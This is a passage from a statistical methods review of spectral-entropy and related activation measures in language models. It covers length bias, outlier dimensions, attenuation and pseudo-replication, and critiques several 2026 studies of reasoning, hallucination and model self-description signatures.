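The estimate could be too low because centring shortens the activations but removes little of the noise. If the average activation accounts for three quarters of the squared length, the noise is four times as large relative to what remains, and the limit rises to about 0.006 nats.

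Real noise also doesn't spread evenly. Khatri found that it affects the directions in which activations vary most, so it mostly changes the large eigenvalues, and the sensitivity formula is a better guide to its effect. In the worst case, rounding would push every token 1 per cent further from the average along the main direction. This would raise the first eigenvalue by 2 per cent and lower H by 0.006 in the three-direction example. If rounding instead pushed each token randomly toward or away from the average along that direction, the pushes would mostly cancel over 200 tokens and H would change by less than 0.001.

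All of these figures assume that both runs have the same text.

### Longer texts have higher entropy

Centring limits the spectral entropy of T tokens to ln(T − 1), because the centred rows sum to zero, so each row is minus the sum of the others.

Most texts have a spectral entropy well below this ceiling, but text length still affects the measured value. Suppose a model's activations vary equally along 25 directions and not at all along the others, and each token is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The true spectral entropy is ln 25 = 3.22 nats. The sample value is lower because, by chance, a finite sample varies more along some directions than others. According to random matrix theory, the expected shortfall for T tokens is about 25/(2T) nats.

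| Tokens | Ceiling, ln(T − 1) | Expected spectral entropy | Expected participation ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 3.89 | 2.97 | 16.7 |
| 100 | 4.60 | 3.09 | 20.0 |
| 200 | 5.29 | 3.16 | 22.2 |
| 400 | 5.99 | 3.19 | 23.5 |
| Unlimited | none | 3.22 | 25.0 |

If the researcher in the constructed study had compared 200-token answers in one condition with 100-token answers in the other, the difference in length alone would have produced a difference of about 0.06 nats. She would not notice it in a single pair of runs, because the minimal detectable change there is 0.42 nats. But with 20 prompts and five runs per condition, the average difference has a standard error of 0.021 nats, so the length effect would be nearly three standard errors. She would probably report a significant change in how the model represents the two conditions when only the length had changed.

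Statisticians know this problem from ordinary Shannon entropy. Estimating the entropy of r categories from the observed frequencies in n samples gives a value that is too low by about (r − 1)/(2n) nats on average, as *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) explains. For 25 categories and 100 samples, the bias is 0.12 nats, almost the same as the shortfall in the table.

*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) proves that the expected estimate of conditional entropy never exceeds the true value and never falls as the sample grows. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about one quantity when another is known. The paper also has a version of this result for conditional von Neumann entropy.

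The proof relies on entropy being concave, which means that a mixture of distributions has an entropy at least as high as the average of their entropies. A sample of 200 is a mixture of all the possible samples of 100 within it, so its entropy is at least as high as their average entropy. The same reasoning applies to the covariance matrices of tokens, apart from a small complication from centring.

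The participation ratio has the same bias. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, studied it for recordings of brain cells and for neural networks. For P inputs and Q neurons, they found that

1/PR(sample) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR(true)

Neuroscientists need the 1/Q term because they record only some of the cells in a brain region. In a language model all the coordinates are available, so the researcher can drop that term and treat each token as an input. For 100 tokens and a true participation ratio of 25, the formula gives 1/(0.01 + 0.04) = 20, the value in the table.

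Jha and Reagen compute the covariance from every token in a batch and describe the result as exact. This is true for that batch, but the batch is a sample of the texts the model might process. The resulting bias is harmless when every measurement uses the same number of tokens, as when Jha and Reagen follow one model through training with a fixed batch size and text length.

All these formulas assume independent samples. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context and often a topic, so 200 tokens of text probably contain less information about the covariance than 200 independent draws. Longer texts also cover more subjects, which can raise the entropy for reasons other than bias. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), effective rank generally rose with text length across eight models, while the participation ratio followed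 a different trend in each model.

### Matching or correcting for length

The simplest remedy is to use the same number of tokens from every text. This usually means truncating longer answers and excluding those that are too short, but excluding them can bias the comparison if one condition produces more short answers than the other. The choice of which tokens to keep also matters. Jha and Reagen report that in deeper layers the use of the available dimensions shifts towards later token positions, so the first 200 tokens of an answer may give different results from the last 200.

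Another option is to draw the same number of tokens at random from each text, compute the entropy, and average over many draws. The values will still be too low, but by a similar amount. The average should include enough draws to make the noise from random sampling negligible. The match is also imperfect, since 100 tokens scattered across a long answer cover more subjects than 100 consecutive tokens from a short one. Repeating the calculation with 50, 100 and 150 tokens shows whether the difference between conditions depends on the sample size.

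Dividing the entropy H by its ceiling, ln(T − 1), does not correct for text length. The ceiling keeps growing with length, while the entropy levels off. In the 25-direction example, H/ln(T − 1) is 0.67 for 100 tokens and 0.60 for 200, so the longer text now appears to have the lower entropy.

Chakraborty and colleagues pool the tokens from many prompts and divide the effective rank and participation ratio by K, the number of tokens or the number of coordinates, whichever is smaller. In one test, they ranked the eight models using different numbers of prompts. The participation ratio rankings from 10 and 1,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.05, so 10 prompts were too few to rank the models by this measure. For effective rank, the correlation was 0.57. Ten prompts of 100 tokens give at most 1,000 tokens, fewer than the number of coordinates in most of these models, so K depended on the sample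 size.

Rankings from 100 or more prompts had correlations of at least 0.98 with the 1,000-prompt ranking. This agreement is partly automatic, because the code takes the first suitable texts in a dataset, so the 1,000 prompts include the first 100. The values can also change while the ranking stays stable. The participation ratio for one model fell from 0.007 to 0.004 as the sample grew beyond 100 prompts.

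A bias correction is available for the participation ratio, which can be written as a ratio of two averages. The denominator averages squared similarities between pairs of tokens, and the usual calculation includes pairs of each token with itself. A token is far more similar to itself than to other tokens, so these pairs inflate the denominator and make the participation ratio too small. Chun and colleagues average only over distinct tokens, which removes nearly all the bias. They report that the corrected estimate did not depend on sample size in brain recordings or in a large language model. The method still assumes that the inputs are independent draws, which neighbouring tokens are not, and it doesn't correct spectral entropy.

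Chun and colleagues also correct for measurement noise using two recordings of the same inputs. Wherever the formula multiplies two activations, one comes from the first recording and the other from the second. Noise that is independent between the recordings then averages out. For a language model, the recordings could be two passes over the same saved text at different batch sizes. Khatri's results suggest that some rounding error is common to all batch sizes, which the method could not remove. The method also cannot be used on two sampled answers, because their tokens don't match.

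### A few very large dimensions

The activations of many language models have a few coordinates with much more variance than the rest. If one direction holds a share s of the variance, the spectral entropy is

H = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s) + (1 − s) × H(rest)

where H(rest) is the entropy of the remaining directions by themselves. With s = 0.9, a difference of 0.5 nats in the rest changes H by only 0.05 nats. A small change in s, meanwhile, can change H considerably. If H(rest) is 3.5 nats, H is 0.68 when s is 0.90 and 0.56 when s is 0.92. The measure then mostly reflects the size of one direction, whatever the other thousands are doing.

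A single token can have the same effect. In many models the first token of a text has a much longer activation than the others. Suppose it is 100 times as far from the average as a typical token, and the other tokens have a spectral entropy of 3.5 nats. Including the first token would lower the entropy to about 0.17 for a 200-token text and about 0.30 for a 400-token text, where the first token has a smaller share of the variance. Rerunning the prompts would not reveal the problem, since the first token is present every time. A researcher can leave out the first token, or at least compute H both ways.

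Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether large coordinates were driving their results, using 2,048 token activations from the last layer of each model. They limited the values of the five highest-variance coordinates to within three standard deviations of the average, then recomputed both measures. On average, the largest coordinate held about 9 per cent of the variance and the top five held about 19 per cent, with a maximum of 31 per cent. Limiting the values did not change the ranking of the eight models.

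This is a fairly weak test. If a coordinate's values are roughly normal, only about 0.3 per cent of them are beyond three standard deviations, so even a coordinate with very large variance would keep nearly all of that variance. The test mainly affects coordinates with a few extreme tokens. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation would test more directly whether high-variance coordinates matter, but it would produce a different measure.

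The last layer is also the easy case. In the middle layers of all eight models, the participation ratio and effective rank were at their minimum possible values, so one direction held essentially all the variance. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that these layers do not distinguish the models. Many researchers take activations from middle layers, where spectral entropy computed this way may contain very little information.

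### Claims of spectral signatures in 2026

Several recent papers claim that you can tell from the spectrum of a model's activations or attention weights whether the model is reasoning or making things up. Each claim holds only if the difference between conditions is larger than the noise and has no simpler explanation, such as text length.

*The Spectral Geometry of Thought* (Liu, 2026) compared 13 reasoning tasks with 6 factual recall tasks in 11 models. It fitted a power law to the singular values of each activation matrix, with the k-th value proportional to k^−α, rather than computing entropy. A low α means the variance is spread over many directions, so it should usually go with high spectral entropy.

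According to the abstract, α was significantly lower for reasoning in 9 of the 11 models, but in the results table it was significantly lower in seven, significantly higher in two and not significantly different in the other two. When Liu used only generated tokens, the difference was positive in six models and negative in five. The three basic Qwen models were among those that changed sign. Liu attributes the reversal to a large shift in α between prompt and answer, but the direction of the supposed signature still depends on the choice of tokens.

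The same table lists α for reasoning and factual tasks, but the two columns do not differ by the amount reported. For Pythia-1B, they differ by 1.836 − 1.347 = +0.49, while the reported difference is −0.096. In every model, the difference between the columns matches the shift between prompt and answer that Liu reports elsewhere, so the columns are probably mislabelled.

The p-values also look wrong. The table gives a value below 10⁻²⁸ for one model, but with 19 tasks, the difference between the two groups would have to be roughly 170 times its standard error to produce a p-value that small. Liu probably counted something other than tasks, such as layers, as separate observations.

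Liu used greedy decoding "for reproducibility", and his methods section describes no repeated runs, so there is no estimate of how much α would vary for one task if the model worded its answer differently. Answers were capped at 200 tokens but could still differ in length.

Text length could easily affect α, since the number of singular values in the fit equals the number of tokens. If the values followed a power law, adding more of them would not change the exponent. If they fell exponentially, doubling the number of values would roughly double the fitted α. Liu reports an average R² above 0.85, which shows that the power law is a reasonable description, but the values could still deviate from it in this way. In his analysis of individual tokens he used sliding windows of 10 tokens, so each estimate of α comes from 10 points.

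Khazem's claim is about hallucination, a model's confident but false statements. He used six models and six benchmarks, generated one greedy answer per question, and trained a classifier on features of the attention Laplacian, including the entropy described above. The curves for hallucinated and correct answers, averaged over 200 items in each condition, were visibly different. His classifier's AUROC was 2.4 and 6.5 points higher than those of two earlier methods that also used the Laplacian's eigenvalues.

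Length is a particular concern for these features. When β is close to zero, the shares are nearly equal and the entropy is close to ln T, where T is the number of tokens. A text of 200 tokens and one of 150 would then differ by about 0.29 nats regardless of what the model was doing. Khazem computes the entropy at 20 values of β, so a classifier trained on those features may be able to infer text length from the entropies at low β. If hallucinated answers tend to be longer or shorter than correct ones, length alone would help the classifier distinguish them. Comparing it with a classifier trained only on token count would show how much the entropies add beyond length.

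Khazem's second detector, which needs no training, does account for length, by comparing another property of the eigenvalues with that of random matrices of the same size. Its average AUROC was 0.71, but on structured mathematics problems the relationship was reversed: correct answers deviated less from the random matrices than hallucinated ones did.

Khazem also proves that small changes to the Laplacian can change two of his features, the free energy and the spectral form factor, only slightly, but the theorem does not cover entropy. Differentiating the entropy formula, as for the covariance version, shows that a change of size η in the Laplacian can move the entropy by up to about β√C × η, where C is the heat capacity, another of his features. Entropy at high β could therefore be more sensitive to rounding. Khazem's theorem compares two matrices of the same size, so it applies to numerical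 noise on a fixed text and not to differences between sampled answers.

Chakraborty and colleagues make the more modest claim that spectral measures differ consistently between models. They control length better than Liu or Khazem because they cut every model's prompts to the same series of lengths. They also repeated the measurement on two other text collections, and the models' rankings by effective rank correlated at 0.88 to 1.00 across the three. Because these repeats used different prompts, they show whether a model's profile carries over to new text, but they don't measure how much the value for one prompt varies between runs.

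Zhang and colleagues come closest to a retest. They ran every benchmark eight times, sampling at a temperature of 0.6, and found standard deviations below 5 per cent on competition mathematics and below 0.5 per cent on most other benchmarks. However, they report this variation only for the models' accuracy, not for the activation norms that they propose as a sign of reasoning.

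## Sampled generations: activation statistics in self-examination runs

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Dadfar used the variation in activations between sampled answers to one prompt as data. He tested whether the words a model uses to describe its own processing correlate with its activations. If answers that talk more about loops also have more repetitive activations, the model's description of itself may be partly accurate.

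### Fifty answers to one question

The prompt asks the model "What are you?" and has it answer in a long series of numbered observations about itself, which Dadfar calls pulls. In the main experiment, Dadfar sampled 50 answers at temperature 0.7 from Llama 3.1 70B, with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, and computed the norm statistics mentioned earlier for each answer from the activations at layer 5 of 80, including low-frequency spectral power (the strength of slow oscillations). Another statistic, lag-1 autocorrelation, measures how similar the activation at one token is to the activation at the next.

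Dadfar also counted words from five families in each answer. The "loop" family includes "recursive" and "circular", and the "surge" family includes "intensify" and "crescendo". Each answer has one count per family and one value per statistic, and Dadfar computed the correlations across the 50 answers.

The ICC from the constructed study is not useful here, because Dadfar's study uses a single prompt and so has no variance between prompts. Nearly all the differences between its answers come from sampling. The constructed study treated sampling differences as noise, but in Dadfar's study they are the signal, and a second sampled answer is more like a second participant than a retest.

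### Correlations in two models

Answers with more "loop" words had higher autocorrelation (r = 0.44, p = 0.002). The correlation was 0.38 with outliers removed and 0.36 when calculated from ranks. "Surge" words correlated equally strongly with the largest norm.

As a control, Dadfar had the model write 25 texts for each word family on topics where the words come up naturally. For "loop", the topics included roller coasters, knitting and highway interchanges. These texts contained 39 "loop" words on average, compared with 4.4 in the self-examination answers, but the correlation with autocorrelation was only 0.05. Dadfar concludes that the "loop" link is specific to self-examination. The "surge" correlation also appeared in the control texts, so Dadfar treats it as a general link between vocabulary and activations.

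The replication used 50 answers and layer 8 activations from Qwen 2.5-32B, also compressed to 4 bits. Different word families stood out in this model, and they correlated with different statistics. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, gives a test of whether the two correlations in each row differ. A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Model | Words and statistic | r, self-examination (50 answers) | r, descriptive texts (25) | z for the difference |
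| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | "loop", autocorrelation | 0.44 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| Llama | "surge", largest norm | 0.44 | 0.60 | −0.9 |
| Qwen | "mirror", low-frequency power | 0.62 | −0.09 | 3.2 |
| Qwen | "expand", low-frequency power | 0.58 | −0.14 | 3.1 |
| Qwen | "resonance", largest norm | 0.54 | 0.16 | 1.7 |

### Comparing two correlations

Two correlations don't necessarily differ just because one is significant and the other isn't. *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?* gives an example with 120 observations per group, where a correlation of 0.180 is significant and one of 0.179 is not. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *cocor*, describe inferring a difference this way as a common mistake in neuroscience and provide software for comparing the correlations directly.

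For separate groups, the standard method is Fisher's z, which transforms each correlation r to atanh(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. The sampling error of the transformed value is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√(N − 3). For the "loop" correlation, atanh(0.44) is 0.472 and the standard error is 1/√47 = 0.146. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and transforming back gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.18 to 0.64. The same calculation for the control gives −0.35 to 0.44.

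The test of the difference is

z = (0.472 − 0.050)/√(1/47 + 1/22) = 1.63

with a p-value of about 0.10. The data do not establish that "loop" words track autocorrelation more closely in self-examination than in essays about roller coasters. If the true correlations were 0.44 and 0.05, a study would need about 90 texts in each condition to detect the difference four times out of five.

Dadfar's defence of the control does not rule out a real correlation. Dadfar notes that 25 texts give 80 per cent power to detect a correlation of 0.53 and that the observed 0.05 is far below this. But power is how often a study would detect an effect of a given size, so a result below 0.53 does not show that the effect is absent. With 25 texts, a true correlation of 0.44 would fail to reach significance about 40 per cent of the time.

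The evidence from Qwen is better. The correlations for "mirror" and "expand" differ significantly from their controls, although the one for "expand" falls from 0.58 to 0.38 when outliers are removed. The difference for "resonance" is not significant. Dadfar's claim that the correlations disappear outside self-examination therefore has reasonable support for two of the four pairs it covers in the table. Those two do not include the Llama result that leads the paper's abstract.

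The control texts also cover five topics, with five texts each, while the 50 self-examination answers all respond to one question, and Fisher's test doesn't account for this difference. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) shows that pooling groups with different averages can create a correlation where neither group has one. Texts about electrical surges had an average largest norm of 3.04, compared with 2.59 for texts about crowd dynamics, so the "surge" correlation of 0.60 could come largely from differences between topics. Topic differences could also hide a correlation that exists within each topic. Combining correlations calculated within each topic would give a fairer comparison, but would require more than five texts per topic.

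### Control words and the number of tests

Dadfar also tested ten words that should have no connection with self-examination, including "the", "and" and "system", against five activation statistics. Of these 50 tests, 16 were significant at the 5 per cent level, when chance alone would produce 2.5. Most of the significant ones involved spectral power, which correlated with "the" at 0.65, more strongly than with any of the introspective words. Longer answers contain more of every word and accumulate more spectral power.

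Among the control words, "pull" had the highest correlation with autocorrelation, at 0.40. Dadfar sets it aside because the prompt itself uses the word, so its frequency reflects how the model followed the format. But that is a reason to take the result seriously. If the frequency of "pull" predicts autocorrelation almost as well as the frequency of "loop" words does, the "loop" correlation may have more to do with how much the model wrote, or how repetitively, than with what it wrote about itself.

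Fisher's test doesn't apply to the correlations 0.44 and 0.40, because both come from the same 50 answers and share the autocorrelation values. Diedenhofen and Musch list several tests for this case, including Williams' t, which also requires the correlation between the two word counts. For any value of that correlation from 0 to 0.95, t is below 1, so there is no evidence that "loop" predicts autocorrelation better than "pull" does.

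Dadfar applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results, to nine tests: two on the Llama answers, four on runs with altered activations and three on Qwen. All nine remained significant, and the largest adjusted p-value was 0.005. The nine tests exclude two pairings of a word family with a statistic that Dadfar tested and reports as null results. The first Llama experiment alone would allow 30 such pairings, from five word families and six statistics.

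Whether those 30 pairs should count depends on how Dadfar chose the nine. According to the paper, the word families came from an earlier study of three commercial models, and the words' meanings determined the pairings. But the methods section describes the families as clusters of terms that emerged in the open models' answers, and the word "mirror" does not obviously suggest slow oscillations. Dadfar did not preregister the families.

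Even if all 30 pairs counted, the two Llama correlations would still have adjusted p-values of about 0.03, so the number of tests is not the main problem. The correction also addresses only whether each correlation is zero, so the comparison with ordinary writing is as uncertain as before.

### Text length as part of the effect

Dadfar uses raw word counts per answer and does not adjust for length, arguing that length is a consequence of introspection rather than a confound. On this view, a model that examines itself more deeply writes more and uses more introspective words, so adjusting for length would remove part of the effect under study, much as adjusting for lung damage would hide some of the harm from smoking.

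This argument would be good if deeper self-examination were the main reason some answers are longer. With sampling, an answer can also run long because the model missed a natural stopping point or started repeating itself. Repetition could raise both the word counts and the autocorrelation without any accurate self-description. Dadfar excluded nine answers from another experiment because repetitive loops had inflated their counts of introspective words. Milder repetition may remain in the other answers.

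Dadfar also treats length inconsistently. For spectral power, Dadfar divides by the number of tokens and calls this step essential. In Qwen, it reduced the correlation between "resonance" and mid-frequency power from 0.45 to −0.04. "Mirror" and "expand" still correlated with low-frequency power at 0.60 and 0.59, while the correlations for all control words fell below 0.13. The "mirror" and "expand" results are the strongest in the paper because they hold up under both this check and the direct comparison with the control texts. Dadfar also adjusted the "surge" correlation in the control texts for length, which barely changed it, from 0.60 to 0.58.

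For autocorrelation, Dadfar relies on the control texts, which were longer and had nine times as many "loop" words but showed no correlation. But their average length doesn't matter, because a correlation depends on differences between texts. If the essays were all about equally long, length could not produce a correlation.

A partial correlation would address this directly. It removes the linear effect of length from both variables and correlates what is left:

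r(partial) = (r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃)/√[(1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²)]

Here r₁₂ is the correlation of interest, and r₁₃ and r₂₃ are the two variables' correlations with length. If length correlated at 0.6 with "loop" words and 0.3 with autocorrelation, the correlation of 0.44 would fall to 0.34 and remain significant. If length instead correlated at 0.4 with autocorrelation, as "pull" does, the correlation would fall to 0.27, with a p-value of about 0.06.

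Length probably doesn't account for the whole correlation between the number of "loop" words and autocorrelation. The count of "the" is a reasonable stand-in for length, and its correlation with autocorrelation was below 0.32. If the number of "loop" words depended only on length, we would expect its correlation with autocorrelation to be no stronger than that. But length could easily account for enough of the correlation to matter.

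*The First Token Knows* (2026) shows that checking whether a measure merely tracks answer length takes little work. The paper proposes a confidence score based on the first token of a model's answer and tests it for this problem. The raw correlations with length were between −0.11 and −0.25. Wrong answers tend to be both longer and less confident, so the paper then controlled for correctness. The correlations shrank to between −0.02 and −0.04 on one set of questions, but a small dependence on length remained on another, which the paper lists as a limitation. Dadfar could likewise report the raw and adjusted figures side by side, so that readers could use either one depending on whether they consider length a confound.

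Spectral entropy, which also tends to rise with length, would need the same check.

### Attenuation

The ceiling on the personality inventory's correlations was a special case of attenuation, the weakening of a correlation by noise in either measure. The general formula, which *A standard for test reliability in group research* attributes to Spearman, is

r(observed) = r(true) × √(R₁R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. If both measures have a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.70 will appear as about 0.42. Yang and Rouder (2026), in *Estimating correlations across tasks in experimental psychology*, simulated 200 people with a true correlation of 0.7 between two tasks, and noise reduced the observed correlation to 0.41. They point out that testing more people does not help, because each new person's scores are just as noisy. More trials per person do help.

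Dadfar measured neither reliability. A researcher could measure the reliability of the activation statistics by passing each of the 50 saved answers through the model twice, at different batch sizes, recomputing the autocorrelation each time and correlating the two sets of 50 values. This reliability is likely to be high, since rounding moved activations very little in Khatri's experiments, but Khatri did not test models with 4-bit weights. Running the texts again with 16-bit weights would also show whether compression affects the results, which Dadfar names as an open question. The public archive includes the raw outputs of 200 Llama runs and the data for the 50 baseline answers, so much of this may be possible without generating new text, provided the exact tokens can be recovered.

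Recounting the "loop" words in a saved text always gives the same number, so in that sense the counts have a reliability of 1. But Dadfar uses the count as a sign of something about the whole run, and an average of 4.4 words is a small sample. If each run had the same underlying tendency to use "loop" words and they occurred at random, the counts would still have a variance of about 4.4. If the actual variance across answers were 16, only (16 − 4.4)/16 ≈ 0.73 of it would reflect real differences between runs. One could estimate this reliability by counting the words in odd-numbered and even-numbered pulls separately, correlating the two counts, and adjusting for the halved length with the Spearman-Brown formula.

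With reliabilities of 0.73 for the counts and 0.95 for autocorrelation, an observed correlation of 0.44 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.44/√(0.73 × 0.95) = 0.53. *Accounting for Experimental Noise*, a study of yeast genes, uses replicate measurements to make this kind of correction. The correction increases the estimate without making it more certain. If both reliabilities were 0.6, it would turn the interval of 0.18 to 0.64 into 0.31 to 1.07, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1.

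Attenuation also complicates the comparison with the control texts. If autocorrelation is a noisier measure in essays than in numbered lists, the same true correlation will look weaker in the essays. The comparison assumes equal reliability in both conditions, and measuring reliability in each would test that assumption.

The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, also consider errors that both measures share. In chemistry, for example, a mistake in preparing a sample can shift the measurement of every substance in it. Here, the word counts and the activation statistics come from the same generated text, so random variation in sampling can affect both. If a shared influence such as repetition accounted for 44 per cent of the variance in each, the two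 would correlate at 0.44 even with no other connection between them. Noise can therefore strengthen a correlation as well as weaken it, and when it strengthens one, the usual correction would make the estimate worse.

Counting the words in the odd-numbered pulls and computing the autocorrelation from the even-numbered ones can reduce the shared error. This removes accidents confined to a single pull, but not differences in the length or style of the whole answer. For future work, Dadfar suggests a stricter test of whether the parts of an answer that contain "loop" words have higher autocorrelation than the rest of that answer. Total length could not explain such a difference, but local repetition could.

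### Large effects from few runs

Dadfar's study also includes two effects that shrank as the number of runs grew. Both concern a direction in activation space that Dadfar found by comparing activations for the word "glint" in self-examination and in ordinary description.

In the first example, Dadfar added this direction to the activations of Llama 3.1-8B during generation, a technique called steering. In a single pair of runs, the number of introspective words rose from 6 to 952. With 200 runs, 50 in each of four conditions, steering raised the density of introspective words from 11.2 to 14.1, an increase of about a quarter. A raw count and a density can't be compared exactly, but the effect looked far larger in the single pair than in the 200 runs.

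The other example tests whether the direction separates introspective prompts from other prompts, using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. A pilot with 5 prompts per group gave d = 8.87, and a larger test with 20 per group gave 4.27, with an interval of 3.08 to 6.51. Dadfar attributes the drop partly to small-sample inflation.

Part of this inflation is a predictable bias. The denominator of d is an estimated standard deviation, and underestimating it raises d by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers d. For two groups of 5, the bias is about 11 per cent, and correcting for it would reduce 8.87 to about 8.0. Random error matters much more, because with so few prompts the estimated standard deviation can easily be half or one and a half times the true one. A 95 per cent interval around the pilot's 8.87 runs from about 4.4 to 13.3.

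The later value of 4.27 lies just below this interval, so chance alone is a slightly weak explanation. Dadfar notes that the second set of prompts was also more diverse. That would increase the spread within each group and lower d even if the averages stayed the same. Either way, the two groups are far apart, with only one of the 40 prompts in the region where they overlap.

Inflation matters more for the correlations, which are much closer to the significance threshold. Makin and Orban de Xivry simulated pairs of unrelated variables and found that false positives had correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.75 with 15 observations, but only 0.2 to 0.25 with 100. A small study can reach significance only if its estimate is large, so significant results from small studies tend to be overestimates.

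With 50 answers, a correlation must be at least 0.28 to be significant. If the true correlation between "loop" words and autocorrelation were 0.30, about 56 per cent of such studies would reach significance, and the significant correlations would average about 0.39. A new set of 50 answers from the same prompt would therefore probably give a correlation below 0.44. It could well miss significance, which would not show that the original finding was wrong. Generating the answers would cost far less than recruiting 50 new participants, and researchers would this time fix the word families and pairings before looking at the data.

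## Repeated runs counted as independent evidence: two studies

Dadfar's 50 answers all came from one prompt, so they show only how answers to that prompt vary. Most studies that compare activations between conditions draw conclusions about a kind of prompt, such as emotional prompts or reasoning problems. Counting repeated runs of the same prompt as separate evidence about that kind of prompt is pseudo-replication.

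Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes pseudoreplication as confusing the number of data points with the number of independent samples. In his example, ten rats in two groups take a coordination test on three days, and the researchers report a t-test with 28 degrees of freedom, as if they had tested 30 rats. With t = 2.1, this gives p = 0.045, but with the correct 8 degrees of freedom for ten rats, p is 0.069. Lazic found the error in 12 per cent of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36 per cent.

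*From Prompts to Constructs* notes that repeated completions may be independent draws from one model's output distribution without being independent in the way that different people's answers are. Similarly, five runs of one prompt are independent draws from that prompt's distribution, but we learn very little from them about other prompts.

### The design effect

Suppose the researcher in the constructed study wants to know whether emotional prompts raise spectral entropy. She writes 20 emotional and 20 neutral prompts and samples five answers to each. As before, the variance is 0.09 between prompts and 0.0225 within a prompt. Spectral entropy averages 0.10 nats higher for the emotional prompts.

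If she treats the 100 runs in each condition as independent, each has a variance of 0.1125, and the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.1125/100) = 0.047. The gap is then 2.1 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.04. But the 100 runs come from only 20 prompts, each run five times. The average of a prompt's five runs has a variance of 0.0945, so the correct standard error is √(2 × 0.0945/20) = 0.097. With that standard error, the gap is about one standard error, and the p-value is about 0.31.

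For n prompts with k runs each, the correct variance of a condition's average is (B + W/k)/n, or (kB + W)/(nk). The naive variance is (B + W)/(nk). Dividing one by the other gives

(kB + W)/(B + W) = 1 + (k − 1) × B/(B + W) = 1 + (k − 1) × ICC

Survey statisticians call this ratio the design effect, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, recommends applying it to model evaluations. Here it is 1 + 4 × 0.80 = 4.2, so the naive standard error is too small by a factor of √4.2 = 2.05. The 100 runs give about as much information about emotional prompts as one run each of 24 different prompts would.

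A more reliable measure makes the error worse, because repeated runs of a prompt then add less new information. With the similar prompts from the constructed study, where the ICC was 0.10, the design effect would be only 1.4. The next table uses the ICC of 0.80 and 20 prompts per condition. Its last column gives the approximate chance that the naive test gives a significant result when emotional and neutral prompts do not differ in general.

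| Runs per prompt | Design effect | Naive standard error (nats) | Correct standard error (nats) | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.106 | 0.106 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.2 | 0.047 | 0.097 | 34% |
| 10 | 8.2 | 0.034 | 0.096 | 49% |
| 50 | 40.2 | 0.015 | 0.095 | 76% |

Two sets of 20 prompts will almost never have exactly the same average, so with enough runs the naive test will find a difference between any two sets. The problem is worst with a single prompt per condition. Lazic cites a false-positive rate of 37 per cent for two groups of ten observations with a within-group correlation (ICC) of 0.30, which is equivalent to running one prompt ten times in each condition. With an ICC of 0.80, the rate would be about 75 per cent.

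Whether this is an error depends on the claim. If the researcher only wants to know whether these 40 prompts differ, the variance between prompts is not a source of error, and the standard error is √(2 × 0.0225/100) = 0.021. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* makes the same point about mice, that repeated measurements mislead when the experiment is meant to tell us about more animals than the one measured. Haase and colleagues relate the problem to the fixed-effect fallacy in psychology, which is to analyse a sample of stimuli as if no others existed. Using the same prompts in both conditions removes most of the variance between prompts, but that is impossible when the prompts are what differs between conditions.

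### Fifteen generations from ten prompts

Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, applied measures of brain activity to GPT-2-medium, an old model with 345 million parameters. They compared five conditions:

- reasoning prompts, such as a request for a proof
- instructions to repeat a word or phrase
- the reasoning prompts at a temperature of 2.5, which makes the text close to random
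- the reasoning prompts after removing 12 of the 16 attention heads in each of the top four layers
- the reasoning prompts after adding random noise to the weights of those layers

Each condition had 15 trials of 256 generated tokens. Ugail and Howard recorded 32 randomly chosen coordinates at each of four layers, so each trial gave 128 series of 256 values.

They computed two measures from these series. The Hurst exponent describes how long fluctuations persist. A value of 0.5 means that past fluctuations don't help predict later ones, and higher values mean that trends last. Ugail and Howard converted it into a score that peaks at 0.7, a value typical of waking brains. Metastability describes how much the synchrony among the series varies. They filtered each series to keep oscillations with periods of roughly 7 to 20 tokens, calculated how well the 128 oscillations lined up at every token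 on a scale from 0 to 1, and took the standard deviation of those values over the text.

The final index, Ψ′, averages the two scores after standardising each across all 75 trials. A trial's Ψ′ therefore depends on the other trials in the pool, and dropping one condition would change every value. This makes it hard to state a noise floor for Ψ′ that another study could use.

The average Ψ′ was 0.41 for reasoning, −0.58 for repetition, −0.19 at high temperature, and 0.17 and 0.19 for the two damaged models. Ugail and Howard report a significant overall difference (F = 3.75, p = 0.008). When they compared reasoning with each of the other four conditions, only the difference from high temperature remained significant after correction for multiple tests (t = 4.98, d = 1.82).

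Even before considering pseudo-replication, the results table and the reported tests can't both be right. For reasoning against repetition, the text reports t = 2.48, which was not significant after correction, but the averages and standard errors in the table imply t ≈ 7.9. They also imply an overall F of about 23.

Ugail and Howard drew each trial's prompt at random from a set of ten, with replacement. They warn that the variation between trials therefore mixes generation noise with differences between prompts, and recommend treating the prompt as a random effect or reporting results for each prompt in future analyses.

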